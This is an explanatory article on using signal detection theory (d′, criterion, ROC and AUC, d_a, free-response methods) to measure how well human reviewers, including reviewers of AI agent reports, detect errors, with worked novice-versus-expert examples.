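# Signal detection theory for measuring how well human reviewers detect errors

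## Why does the share of errors caught not show how good a reviewer is?

Signal detection theory is a statistical account of how people choose between two possibilities when the evidence is uncertain. Researchers developed it in the early 1950s in work on radar and the detection of faint lights, and have since applied it to X-ray reading, memory research, lie detection, jury decisions and factory inspection. The theory separates how well a person can tell the two possibilities apart from how much evidence the person requires before saying that something is there.

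People who review finished work face this kind of choice with every item, whether it is a colleague's code, a chest X-ray, or a report from an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps). When reviewers are tested on work with known errors, the share they catch does not by itself show how skilled they are, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every error.

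### The four outcomes of a review

A study of reviewers needs an answer key that records which outputs contain an error (flawed) and which don't (clean). Rejecting a flawed output is a hit, and accepting one is a miss. Rejecting a clean output is a false alarm. Accepting a clean output is called a correct rejection because the reviewer correctly rejects the idea that an error is present. *Statistical Decision Theory* traces these terms to the military in the Second World War, when crews had to decide whether to drop a depth charge on something that might be an enemy submarine.

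These four counts give only two independent measures of the reviewer. The hit rate is hits divided by flawed outputs, and the false-alarm rate is false alarms divided by clean outputs. The miss rate is one minus the hit rate, and the correct-rejection rate is one minus the false-alarm rate.

"Sensitivity" means different things in medicine and in signal detection theory. Doctors use it for the hit rate, and call one minus the false-alarm rate "specificity". In signal detection theory, sensitivity is the ability to tell flawed items from clean ones. A radiologist who calls every scan abnormal has a sensitivity of 100% in the medical sense but zero in the signal detection sense. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, set out the limits of medical sensitivity and specificity as measures of diagnostic performance.

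A test made up only of flawed outputs therefore cannot measure ability. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives a parallel case from memory research. A participant studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw this one" to each. The score is 100%, which could come from someone with a superb memory or from an amnesiac who says yes to every face. Adding 25 new faces separates the two, because the amnesiac will say yes to those as well and drop to 50%. Wixted calls leaving out new items a surprisingly common mistake. Including clean items does not help much if the conclusions still rest on the hit rate. Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring memory is harder than you think*, cite several published memory studies that do this, and others that report both hit and false-alarm rates but in effect draw their conclusions from the hits.

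### Two overlapping distributions

The theory assumes that every output leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion that something is wrong. The degree varies because some errors are obvious while others, such as a mistake in a unit conversion, are hard to spot, because a clean report may contain a correct figure that looks odd, and because the reviewer's attention drifts. If one could plot the suspicion that each clean output arouses, the values would form a hump, and the values for flawed outputs would form another hump further up the scale. The humps overlap, so some clean outputs look worse than some flawed ones, and the reviewer can't sort those correctly from the available evidence, however hard they try.

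Suspicion varies by degree, but the reviewer must either object or accept, so the reviewer sets a threshold, also called a criterion, and objects when suspicion is above it. The hit rate is the share of the flawed hump above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the clean hump above it. Lowering the threshold increases both rates, and raising it reduces both. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the only way to get more hits and fewer false alarms together is to reduce the overlap between the humps.

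Suppose the two humps are normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal width, with their centres two standard deviations apart, and the threshold is measured in standard deviations from the centre of the clean one. At a threshold of 1, midway between the centres, the hit rate is 84% and the false-alarm rate is 16%. At 0.5 the rates are 93% and 31%, and at 0 they are 98% and 50%. The reviewer's ability to tell flawed items from clean ones is the same in all three cases, but with equal numbers of each, the percentage of correct verdicts falls from 84 to 81 to 74.

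Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in the inspectors' threshold for calling an item faulty, and that this finding has led to remedies that would fail if the cause were declining sensitivity. They also report that radiologists in the 1940s were found to classify the same X-rays differently. The profession found this disturbing and mysterious until researchers discovered that it was partly due to differing thresholds.

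The model behind signal detection theory dates from 1860, when Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental psychology, proposed that the felt heaviness of a weight varies from one lift to the next because of random noise in the nervous system. He assumed that this noise follows the normal curve, which Gauss had applied to physical measurement. A lighter weight will then sometimes really feel heavier, and the frequency of such mistakes can be used to calculate how far apart the two sensations are, in standard deviations. In 1927 Louis Thurstone extended the method to qualities with no physical scale, such as preference between two brands. *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) applied it to observers looking for light signals against a uniform background, who see one display at a time and must say whether a signal is there. These observers need a threshold for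 saying yes, whereas a person comparing two weights only has to pick the heavier. *Rediscovering the Past* identifies this element, response bias, as signal detection theory's addition to Fechner's work.

### How to calculate d′ and c

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two humps, measured in standard deviations. Nobody can observe the humps directly, but the two rates are enough to calculate the distance if both humps are normal and equally wide.

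The calculation uses the function z, which converts a proportion p into a number of standard deviations from the centre of the normal curve. A proportion p of the area under the curve lies to the left of z(p). Half the area lies to the left of the centre, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. The function is NORM.S.INV in Excel and qnorm in R.

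Put the centre of the clean hump at zero and the threshold at t. A share equal to the false-alarm rate lies above t, which means that t = −z(false-alarm rate). The flawed hump has its centre at d′, and a share equal to the hit rate lies above the same threshold, so t − d′ = −z(hit rate). Subtracting one equation from the other gives

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The threshold comes out of the same two equations. The neutral place for it is midway between the centres, at d′/2, and c measures how far the reviewer's threshold lies from that midpoint:

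c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]/2.

A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell flawed work from clean work, and larger values mean the distributions for the two are further apart. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to object, and a negative c means the reviewer objects readily. The signs need checking in older work, because some papers drop the minus sign from c, which reverses its meaning, and some define z from the upper end of the curve, which swaps the two terms of d′.

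### Rates of 0 and 1

The formulas fail for a reviewer who raises no false alarms or who catches every error. The normal curve never reaches zero at either end, so z(0) is minus infinity and z(1) is plus infinity. A reviewer who rejects 84 of 100 flawed reports and none of 100 clean ones would therefore have a calculated sensitivity of infinity. The reviewer probably does raise false alarms, but too rarely for one to appear in 100 clean reports.

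The usual remedy is to move the rates slightly away from 0 and 1. Before dividing, the log-linear correction adds 0.5 to both the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to both the number of flawed outputs and the number of clean outputs. For the reviewer above, the hit rate becomes 84.5/101, the false-alarm rate becomes 0.5/101 (about 0.005), and d′ is 3.56.

Another method, the 1/(2N) rule, changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/N and 1 with (N − 0.5)/N, where N is the number of outputs the rate is based on. Wixted recommends a standard correction, using this rule as an example, and remarks that the choice of correction rarely matters for the concepts. The choice can still affect the estimates of d′. In *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, Hautus (1995) simulated 10,000 experiments for each of many combinations of true d′, threshold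 and number of trials. The log-linear correction was usually more accurate, and its errors were always underestimates, while the 1/(2N) rule could overestimate or underestimate d′. With a true d′ of 3, a strict observer and 100 trials, the 1/(2N) estimates averaged 3.12, against 2.98 for the log-linear correction. With a true d′ of 1 and a lax observer with a 95% false-alarm rate, the 1/(2N) estimates averaged only 0.56.

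The log-linear correction errs in a known direction, which is a good reason to prefer it. Its advocates apply it to every reviewer, even those whose rates are far from 0 or 1, so that all the data are treated the same way. But it doesn't make up for a poor test, because the corrected d′ still depends on the number of reports. If the reviewer with no false alarms had seen only 25 flawed and 25 clean reports and caught 21 of the errors (the same 84%), the corrected d′ would be 3.01 instead of 3.56, only because the test was shorter. If many reviewers have rates of 0 or 1, the items are probably too easy or too few, and Wixted advises fixing the procedure before applying a correction.

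### A novice and an expert

In an invented example, a novice and an expert each review the same 200 agent reports, 100 flawed and 100 clean. The novice rejects 84 flawed reports and 31 clean ones, while the expert rejects 60 flawed reports and 11 clean ones.

The novice caught errors in 24 more reports than the expert did, but also sent back nearly three times as many sound reports. For the novice, z(0.84) is 0.99 and z(0.31) is −0.50, which gives a d′ of 1.49 and a c of −0.25. For the expert, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.11) is −1.23, which gives a d′ of 1.48 and a c of +0.49. (The log-linear correction changes the two values of d′ to 1.47 and 1.46.) According to the model, the two detect errors equally well, but the expert has to be more suspicious of a report before objecting to it.

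Other common measures lead to different conclusions. Percent correct is the share of all 200 verdicts that match the answer key. Precision is the share of the reviewer's objections that are justified, which is 84 of 115 for the novice and 60 of 71 for the expert. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the hit rate, a kind of average that leans towards the lower of the two. According to *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015), F1 comes from information retrieval, where the hit rate is called recall and is the share of relevant documents that a search returns.

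| Measure | Novice | Expert | Favours | Hits it implies for the novice at 11 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 84% | 60% | Novice | 84 |
| F1 | 0.78 | 0.70 | Novice | 71 |
| Percent correct | 76.5% | 74.5% | Novice | 64 |
| d′ | 1.49 | 1.48 | Neither | 60 |
| Precision | 73% | 85% | Expert | 30 |

### What each measure assumes

The last column of the table explains the disagreement. Brady and colleagues point out that comparing two people with different false-alarm rates always means asking who would have had more hits if both had raised the same number of false alarms. The novice had 31 false alarms and the expert had 11, so ranking them requires guessing how many errors the novice would still catch if he or she were as cautious as the expert. Every measure includes such a guess, even if the person using it doesn't realize it.

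Swets (1986), in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, turned this into a test of the measures themselves. Any measure gives the same score to many different pairs of hit rate and false-alarm rate. Using it to measure ability implies that one person of fixed ability would produce those pairs as their threshold moves, which can be checked against real data. In the example, the hit rate implies that the novice could make 20 fewer false alarms and still catch 84 errors. Precision implies that hits would fall in proportion to false alarms, down to 30. The expert catches 60, and so beats the novice on precision, loses on the hit rate, F1 and percent correct, and ties on d′.

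According to Swets's analysis, percent correct implies that a reviewer is always in one of three states: certain that an error is present, certain that there is none, or completely ignorant and guessing. The novice's figures would then mean that he knew for certain that 53 reports were flawed and 53 were clean, and guessed on the other 94, objecting to about two in three. The expert would have been certain about only 49 reports of each kind. The novice's lead consists entirely of this difference, which depends on assuming that no reviewer is ever mildly suspicious. But reviewers often are. Wixted notes that people give graded answers when asked how sure they are. Swets found that all-or-none models clearly conflict with data from a wide range of tasks, and he gave measures of this family a "D" on his informal scale.

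Percent correct also depends on the share of items that contain errors. Gilbert criticized a colleague's scoring of tornado forecasts for this reason in 1885, since a forecaster can score very well by never predicting a tornado. If 10 in every 100 reports contained an error and both reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the novice would score 70.5% and the expert 86.1%, reversing the original ranking. Their F1 ranking would also reverse, with 0.36 for the novice and 0.46 for the expert.

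F1 also ignores correct rejections. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on choosing language models to grade the output of other models, treats this as a fatal flaw wherever both kinds of mistake matter. It recommends balanced accuracy instead, which is the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate. This average does not depend on the share of flawed items, but it still depends on the reviewer's threshold. With equal numbers of flawed and clean reports, balanced accuracy equals percent correct, and the novice scores higher, 76.5 to 74.5. Wixted says that this average "is not a good idea" as a measure of a person's ability to discriminate.

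Someone choosing an automated grader whose threshold will stay fixed wants to know how it performs at that threshold, and balanced accuracy is a reasonable measure of that if the two kinds of mistake are about equally bad. Likewise, a manager can use precision to judge what share of a reviewer's objections will be worth following up. But none of these figures measures how well a person sees errors. Under the equal-variance model, the novice could quickly learn to match the expert's figures just by objecting less often.

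That conclusion depends on d′, which Swets gives only a "C". Of the assumptions d′ makes, the doubtful one is equal width, meaning that suspicion varies as much among flawed outputs as among clean ones. Real errors range from blatant to nearly invisible, so suspicion may well vary more among flawed outputs, and d′ would then change with the threshold.

Brady and colleagues show that the usual measures can rank the wrong person higher. In their example, two imaginary people, Tim and John, each judge 1,000 pictures they have seen before and 1,000 they have not. Tim has 900 hits and 500 false alarms, while John has 800 hits and 150 false alarms. John's d′ is about 1.9 and Tim's is about 1.3, and the other usual measures also favour John. But the example also gives the strength of every memory, which makes it possible to work out how Tim would do with John's stricter threshold. He would have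 850 hits and 100 false alarms, better than John on both counts. The figures are made up, but Brady and colleagues modelled them on the kind of data that real memory experiments produce.

The novice and the expert are tied only if each reviewer's suspicions follow two normal curves of equal width. The 400 verdicts can't confirm this, because a plain accept or reject gives each reviewer only one operating point (a hit rate and a false-alarm rate), and any single point fits the equal-width model perfectly. Asking the reviewers how confident they are in each verdict gives several points per person, which makes the assumption testable.

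## How does an ROC curve compare reviewers who use different thresholds?

When reviewers rate items on a scale from "surely flawed" to "surely clean" instead of just accepting or rejecting them, researchers can infer what each reviewer would have rejected at several thresholds. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Researchers can then compare two reviewers' hit rates at the same false-alarm rate, even if the reviewers normally use different thresholds.

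### Building the curve from confidence ratings

Suppose the expert from the earlier example rates the same 200 reports on a six-point scale. For the first point on the curve, only the reports rated "surely flawed" count as rejected, which gives 30 hits and 3 false alarms. For the next point, the reports rated "probably flawed" count as rejected too, and so on down the scale. Each row of the table gives the rates that would result if the expert rejected every report with that rating or a more suspicious one.

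| Rating | Flawed reports | Clean reports | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surely flawed | 30 | 3 | 30% | 3% | 1.36 |
| Probably flawed | 30 | 8 | 60% | 11% | 1.48 |
| Possibly flawed | 24 | 20 | 84% | 31% | 1.49 |
| Possibly clean | 9 | 24 | 93% | 55% | 1.35 |
| Probably clean | 5 | 25 | 98% | 80% | 1.21 |
| Surely clean | 2 | 20 | 100% | 100% | – |

The last row counts every report as rejected, so it carries no information, which leaves five useful points. The second row matches the expert's original verdicts (60 hits, 11 false alarms), and the third matches the novice's (84 hits, 31 false alarms). So if the expert had also rejected the "possibly flawed" reports, the two would have matched exactly. This comparison assumes that the ratings are a good guide to what the expert would reject under a laxer standard, but it doesn't assume normal curves. It covers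 only one false-alarm rate, and the novice would have to give ratings too before we could tell whether the two also match at stricter thresholds.

*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) lists three other ways to get several points on the curve, all of which move the threshold itself: changing the instructions, the rewards or the share of flawed items. These methods record actual decisions, whereas using ratings assumes that decisions rest on graded evidence. However, they need a separate round of testing for each point. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) treats fast answers as confident ones. Across 11 datasets on people detecting simple visual patterns, its average sensitivity estimate came within about 5% of the one from confidence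 ratings. Response time is unlikely to work as well for long reports, where it depends on how much there is to check.

Comparing whole curves has reversed some influential findings. For decades, studies of eyewitnesses seemed to show that people identify suspects more accurately when they see the faces in a lineup one at a time, and many police departments changed their procedures. Brady and colleagues explain that these studies relied on the ratio of hits to false alarms, which mostly measures how cautious the witnesses are. When researchers plotted ROC curves, they found that witnesses were, if anything, more accurate when they saw all the faces together.

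### The area under the curve

The usual summary of an ROC curve is the area under it (AUC). You can calculate it by joining the points with straight lines, starting at zero on both axes, and adding up the areas of the strips underneath. Each strip is a trapezoid, so its area is its width times the average of its two heights. The strip between the expert's false-alarm rates of 3% and 11% is 0.08 wide and 0.45 high on average, so its area is 0.036. The six strips add up to an AUC of 0.83.

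The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed report is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, counting ties as half. The expert's 100 flawed and 100 clean reports form 10,000 pairs. The flawed report is rated more suspicious in 7,741 of them, the ratings tie in 1,191, and the clean report is rated more suspicious in the other 1,068. Counting each tie as half gives 8,336.5 out of 10,000, an AUC of 0.83. Someone who guesses would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect reviewer would score 1.

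If suspicion follows two normal curves of equal width, the AUC depends only on d′:

AUC = Φ(d′/√2).

Φ, the inverse of z, converts a number of standard deviations into a proportion. The formula divides d′ by √2 because the difference between two independent suspicions has a standard deviation √2 times that of either one alone. A d′ of 1.48 therefore corresponds to an AUC of Φ(1.48/√2) = 0.85. The trapezoids give a slightly smaller area, partly because straight lines between the points lie below the curve.

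Wixted calls the AUC largely model-free and often more robust than d′ for practical purposes. With few points, though, the trapezoids miss more of the area under the curve, by an amount that depends on where the points fall. If the expert had only accepted or rejected, the single point would give an area of 0.745, which equals his proportion correct. Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein note in *Stop using d′ and start using da* that the trapezoid area is not fully independent of the threshold either.

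A bigger problem is that the AUC gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate, including those at which nobody would work. More than half of the area under the expert's curve comes from false-alarm rates above 55%, and few teams would keep a reviewer who sent back most of their sound work. Two reviewers could have different AUCs even if their curves differed only in that region.

ROC curves can also cross, even when they have the same AUC. Suppose one reviewer has a d′ of 1.5 and suspicions that vary equally for clean and flawed reports. A second reviewer's suspicions have a standard deviation 1.5 times as large for flawed reports as for clean ones, and the two averages are 1.91 clean-report standard deviations apart. Both reviewers have an AUC of 0.86. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the first catches 44% of errors and the second 57%, but at 50%, the first catches 93% and the second 90%. The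 curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 25%, so which reviewer is better depends on how many false alarms are acceptable.

One reply is to report a partial area, which covers only the false-alarm rates that are realistic in practice. Between 0 and 10%, the partial area is 0.041 for the reviewer and 0.054 for the colleague. Dividing by the width of the range, 0.1, gives average hit rates of 41% and 54%. Researchers should choose the range before they see the results, because a different choice can reverse the ranking. A narrow range also contains little data. Only one of the expert's five points lies below 10%, so his partial area would depend heavily on how one drew the line to the next point.

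### When flawed outputs vary more than clean ones

Ratings also make it possible to test the assumption that the two humps are equally wide. Put the centre of the clean hump at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the centre of the flawed hump at μ with a standard deviation of σ. At a threshold t, z(false-alarm rate) = −t and z(hit rate) = (μ − t)/σ. Combining the two gives

z(hit rate) = μ/σ + (1/σ) × z(false-alarm rate).

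In z coordinates, the ROC curve is therefore a straight line with slope s = 1/σ, the spread of the distribution for clean items divided by the spread for flawed ones. The slope is 1 when the two spreads are equal and below 1 when the flawed items have the wider spread.

A line fitted through the expert's five points has a slope of about 0.94, close to the slope of 1 that equal widths would produce. The last column of the table provides a rougher test, since equal widths would also produce the same d′ at every threshold. The five values range from 1.21 to 1.49, a spread that chance could easily produce with 100 reports of each kind. The assumption of equal widths is worth checking for each person. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* plots the ratings of one listener who meets it and another who clearly violates it.

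Slopes well below 1 are common. Levi and colleagues tested 960 people's memory for words and found an average slope of 0.80. In the data that Miyoshi and colleagues analysed, a σ of about 1.5 implies a slope of roughly two-thirds. Sterchi and colleagues found an average of 0.54 among 122 professional airport screeners who rated X-ray images of bags. They suggest that prohibited items, like errors in reports, vary in how hard they are to spot, which widens the hump for bags that contain one.

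For humps of unequal width the replacement for d′ is d_a, the distance between the centres divided by the root-mean-square of the two standard deviations:

d_a = μ/√[(1 + σ²)/2] = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)].

d_a equals d′ when s is 1. Otherwise, d′ changes with the threshold even though ability does not. In an example from Miyoshi and colleagues, σ is 1.5 and the centres are 1.5 apart, so d_a is 1.18 at every threshold. With the threshold at 1, a strict reviewer rejects 63% of flawed items and 16% of clean ones, for a d′ of 1.33. With the threshold at −1, a lax reviewer rejects 95% and 84%, for a d′ of 0.67. Someone using d′ would conclude that the strict reviewer is twice as sensitive, although the two detect errors equally well.

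Sterchi and colleagues observed this with working screeners. They asked 31 of them to inspect some bags as they would at a checkpoint, and to pass others only if they could recognize every object as harmless. The analysis covered the 21 who rejected more bags under the second instruction. For prohibited items that were not in their training system, the hit rate rose from 58% to 71% and the false-alarm rate from 9% to 25%. Their average d′ fell from 1.63 to 1.27, which would suggest that the instruction had made them worse at detecting these items. But d_a, calculated with a slope of 0.6 taken from earlier baggage studies, did not change significantly (1.28 to 1.19). Eye tracking showed that the screeners looked at the items about equally often in both conditions. They also took longer over each bag under the second instruction, which should have helped them.

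Whether the invented expert and novice score about the same also depends on the slope. With a slope of 0.94, the expert's d_a is 1.45 and the novice's is 1.50. With a slope of 0.6, the same verdicts would give 1.20 and 1.57. For studies without ratings, Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating d_a with a slope of 0.5 alongside d′. They warn against assuming that slope for every baggage task, and for document review it is a guess. But if a conclusion changes with the slope, the accept-or-reject data alone cannot support it.

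### A′ and false differences

Another popular measure, A′ ("A-prime"), estimates the area under the curve from a single operating point. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, and provided H is at least as large as F,

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F)/[4H(1 − F)].

The expert's A′ is 0.84 and the novice's is 0.85. A′ was designed to avoid assuming any particular distributions. But like any measure calculated from one pair of hit and false-alarm rates, it implies a particular curve, which is symmetrical, as it is for d′. When the airport screeners became more willing to reject bags, their A′ also fell. Verde, Macmillan and Rotello (2006) found that unequal variance biases measures based on one pair of rates, and that collecting more data does not reduce this bias.

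In *Type I error rates and power analyses for single-point sensitivity measures* (2008), Rotello, Masson and Verde simulated large numbers of experiments and counted how often d′, A′, percent correct and gamma showed a statistically significant difference in sensitivity where none existed. With the usual statistical test, this should happen 5% of the time. The rate was often far higher, and it was lowest when the measure's assumptions matched the way the simulation generated the data. Adding simulated participants raised the rate further, because a larger sample is more likely to make a small but consistent bias statistically significant.

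Levi and colleagues repeated the test with real people. Each participant studied two lists of words and took a memory test on each. Half the words in each test came from the studied list, but the instructions implied that the share was below half in one test and above half in the other. This moved the participants' thresholds without changing how well they remembered the words. The researchers divided the 960 people at random into mock experiments, thousands of times. With 24 people per experiment, d′ differed significantly between the two tests in 13% of the mock experiments, A′ in 12% and d_a in 5%. With 192 people, the figures were 79%, 76% and 15%.

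Even d_a was wrong too often in large samples, which Levi and colleagues attribute to estimating each person's slope from five or fewer points. They suggest a stricter significance level for large studies and expect that testing each person on more items would help. Ratings can also fail when people use too little of the scale, and the researchers excluded 269 of the 1,485 participants for this reason.

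### Do reviewers either find an error or miss it?

All these methods assume that suspicion comes in degrees, which may not be true of document review. A reviewer who recalculates a total and gets a different figure is sure that something is wrong. If nobody recalculates the total, the error arouses no suspicion, and asking for a confidence rating adds no information.

Maeda, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental system for measurement of radiologists' performance by visual search task*, make this argument about X-ray reading. A lung nodule may be hard to spot, but radiologists who find one are usually confident about it, so the decision is effectively yes or no. They propose measuring accuracy and speed in a search task instead. When they tried this with ten radiologists, accuracy was around 95% or higher for every type of lesion. Radiologists with and without board certification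 differed significantly only in speed, and that difference was slight.

Suppose a reviewer finds the error in a flawed report with probability p and is then certain. In all other cases the reviewer has no evidence and objects with probability g. The rates are

hit rate = p + (1 − p)g and false-alarm rate = g.

As g changes, the ROC curve is a straight line from height p on the left-hand axis to the top right corner. The measure of ability is then p = (H − F)/(1 − F), which is 0.55 for the expert and 0.77 for the novice. So if this model is right, the two people who tie on d′ are far apart, and the novice is much better at finding errors. (Percent correct assumes in addition that a reviewer can be certain that a report is clean, which recalculating one figure can't establish.)

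Ratings can test the all-or-none account. If it is right and reviewers rate a report "surely flawed" whenever they find an error, the flawed reports whose errors they miss should have the same spread of ratings as the clean ones. The expert's ratings don't fit this. Among the reports he didn't rate "surely flawed", he rated 54 of 70 flawed ones (77%) as probably or possibly flawed, against 28 of 97 clean ones (29%). He therefore had some inkling of errors that he had not identified.

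This test isn't conclusive, because some people avoid the top of a scale even when they are certain, and that alone can curve an ROC that would otherwise be straight. A better test is to shift reviewers' thresholds with instructions or rewards and see whether the points from their accept-or-reject decisions fall on a straight line or a curve. This takes at least three thresholds, since a straight line fits any two points.

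Brady and colleagues report that memory studies mostly find curves, even when they don't use ratings, although some of the curves are nearly straight. Baggage screening is closer to document review because it also involves searching for something that may be obvious once found. Sterchi and colleagues' pooled baggage-screening ratings formed a roughly straight line in z coordinates, as expected if the evidence is graded and the humps are normal. Data from an earlier baggage study that they cite fit either unequal humps or a two-state theory. People may also differ. According to *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory*, Kapucu, Macmillan and Rotello concluded in 2010 that some participants relied on graded evidence alone while others also used an all-or-none process.

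Document review probably involves both all-or-none and graded evidence. Evidence from a recalculated total is close to all-or-none, although a mismatch can also come from rounding or the reviewer's own slip. How well a source supports a claim is a matter of degree, and so is the hunch that leads a reviewer to recalculate one figure and not another. If review does involve both, the ROC curve would start partway up the left-hand axis and bend from there. Researchers could check for this by making "I found an error" a separate rating at the top of the scale and analyzing the remaining ratings separately.

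The AUC can rank reviewers whether the evidence is normally distributed or detection is all-or-none. If detection is all-or-none, the area under the straight line is (1 + p)/2, which rises with p, the probability that a reviewer finds an error. The trapezoidal rule gives this area exactly if reviewers reserve the top rating for errors they have found. Both d′ and d_a assume normal distributions, so neither is reliable if detection is all-or-none. If one reviewer has more hits and fewer false alarms than another, every measure of ability calculated from those two rates alone ranks that reviewer higher, but the AUC can still reverse the ranking if their ROC curves cross.

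### Choosing between two outputs

Two-alternative forced choice also removes the need for a threshold. The reviewer sees one flawed output and one clean one and says which is flawed, so they only have to compare the two, as in Fechner's experiments with weights. In theory, the share of correct choices equals the AUC, whatever the shape of the two evidence distributions. If both are normal with equal variance, d′ is √2 × z(share correct). If detection is all-or-none, the reviewer finds the error with probability p and otherwise guesses correctly half the time, so the share correct is again (1 + p)/2.

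Brady and colleagues gave a simulated forced-choice test to Tim and John, the imaginary pair whom the usual measures ranked in the wrong order. In 10,000 choices between an old picture and a new one, Tim was right 87.8% of the time and John 78.9%. These scores convert to d′ values of 1.65 and 1.14, which correctly rank Tim ahead. The usual measures of forced-choice performance all rise and fall together, so switching between them can't reverse a ranking.

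Forced choice reduces response bias but may not eliminate it. Reviewers may favour whichever output they see first, so researchers need to randomize the order. Forced choice also produces no false-alarm rate and no estimate of c, so researchers can't use it to predict how much sound work a reviewer would send back. Reviewers at work usually see one output at a time, and nobody tells them that exactly one of two is flawed. Someone who is told this can identify the flawed report without reading it, by completely verifying the other one.

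Long documents add more difficulties. Each answer requires reading two reports, so 200 reports produce only 100 answers. If both reports cover the same task, a reviewer can look for places where they disagree, which is easier than finding an error in one report alone. If they cover different tasks, the reviewer has to compare suspicions about unrelated material. Neither a choice nor a confidence rating records where the reviewer thinks the error is, so someone who picks the flawed report after mistaking a correct sentence for an error still gets credit for finding the real one.

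## How can a study score reviewers who must say where the error is?

A reviewer who rejects a flawed report because they mistook a correct sentence for an error still scores a hit, even though the author gets a mistaken complaint and the real error goes unnoticed. Confidence ratings don't help, since the reviewer may be very sure about the wrong sentence.

The same problem arises when radiologists read scans. Dev Chakraborty, who developed many of the methods described below, argues in *The FROC paradigm and visual search* that counting a hit whenever a reader calls a diseased patient's scan abnormal hides differences in skill. Experts who call such a scan abnormal have usually found the disease, while non-experts are more likely to have picked the wrong spot. In one comparison reported in *Investigation of methods for analyzing location specific observer performance data* (2008), ordinary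 ROC analysis had a 24% chance of detecting a real difference, compared with 41% for a method that uses location.

### Four formats

Radiology researchers use four formats, which differ in what they ask the reader to do.

| Format | What the reviewer does | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| ROC | Rates the whole item once | Faults that have no particular place |
| Location ROC | Rates the whole item and marks the single most suspicious place | Items with at most one error |
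| Region of interest | Rates each region that the researchers have defined | Items with natural divisions |
| Free response | Marks any number of places and rates each one | Items that may have several errors anywhere |

Giving an item a single overall rating loses no information when the fault affects the whole item. Chakraborty's example is diffuse interstitial lung disease, which by definition spreads through the lungs, so a reviewer has no specific location to mark. A report that answers the wrong question has the same kind of fault.

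In location ROC, a response counts as a hit only if the reviewer marks the right place. The reviewer has to mark one place on every item, even one that looks clean, so some marks are guesses. Because each item gets only one mark, the format can't record a second error.

In the region-of-interest format, reviewers rate every part of the item, which makes the analysis simple. The regions can be anatomical ones such as "apex of the lung", and researchers need not draw them on the image. But asking for a rating of each region directs reviewers to places they might otherwise have skipped, so the format is a poor test of whether they would have looked there unprompted.

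Free response is closest to ordinary reviewing, in which people comment wherever they see a problem and leave the rest unmarked. It is also the hardest to score, and most of the methods below address that difficulty.

### From tones to X-rays

The free-response format began in hearing research. In 1961 Egan, Greenberg and Schulman asked listeners to press a button whenever they heard a brief tone against background noise. The tones could come at any moment while a light was on, and the listeners didn't know how many there would be. In 1969 Miller introduced a curve for plotting the results of such experiments.

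Philip Bunch and colleagues brought the method to X-rays in the late 1970s, using planted errors. They drilled 10 to 20 small holes at random places in each of ten Teflon sheets and put a block of plastic on top to make the holes harder to see. They chose X-ray settings at which observers in a trial run found about half of the holes. The observers knew only that each sheet had between 0 and 30 holes. They marked every hole they thought they saw on a transparent overlay and rated it from 1 to 4. A second set of X-rays, on which the holes were easy to see, served as the answer key. In *The FROC paradigm*, an earlier version of the same chapter, Chakraborty calls this study a template for running such an experiment.

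### Marks, ratings and the rule for accepting a mark

A mark is a place that the reviewer points to as a possible error. The reviewer gives each mark its own rating, based on how confident they are that the place is wrong. The lowest rating means "just possibly an error", and a reviewer who sees no possible errors in a report leaves it unmarked. Some studies have used the lowest rating to mean "nothing to report here", which Chakraborty criticizes as wasting a level of the scale.

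Researchers then sort the marks into true marks, which are on an error, and false marks, which are not. This requires a rule for how close to an error a mark must be to count as true. Chakraborty's rule of thumb for a round lesion 10 mm across is to count any mark within 10 mm of the lesion's centre. Bunch and colleagues allowed about 1 mm for their tiny holes. *One-view digital breast tomosynthesis as a stand-alone modality for breast cancer detection* allowed 2 cm. *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Model for Detecting Rib Fractures*, which tested software that draws boxes around fractures, required an overlap of more than 30% with the box in the answer key.

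Chakraborty advises against applying any such rule rigidly. A patient can get the right treatment even if the radiologist and surgeon don't agree on the exact centre of a lesion, so a mark only needs to lead the next person to the right place. In doubtful cases, researchers should ask an expert who is not one of the readers under test. If a reviewer marks the same error twice, the researchers keep the higher rating and discard the other mark rather than count it as false.

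### Why the FROC curve has no natural area

Two figures summarize the marks at or above a given rating:

lesion localization fraction (LLF) = true marks ÷ all errors in the set

non-lesion localization fraction (NLF) = false marks ÷ all reports in the set

The free-response ROC (FROC) curve plots the LLF against the NLF as the threshold falls. The LLF is a true fraction and can't exceed 1. The NLF can, because it is the average number of false marks per report. For example, 35 false marks on 21 reports give an NLF of 1.67. Hutchinson (2007), in *Free-response operator characteristic models for visual search*, explains that a search through an image has no separate trials, so researchers can't count the chances to raise a false alarm and can observe only a rate.

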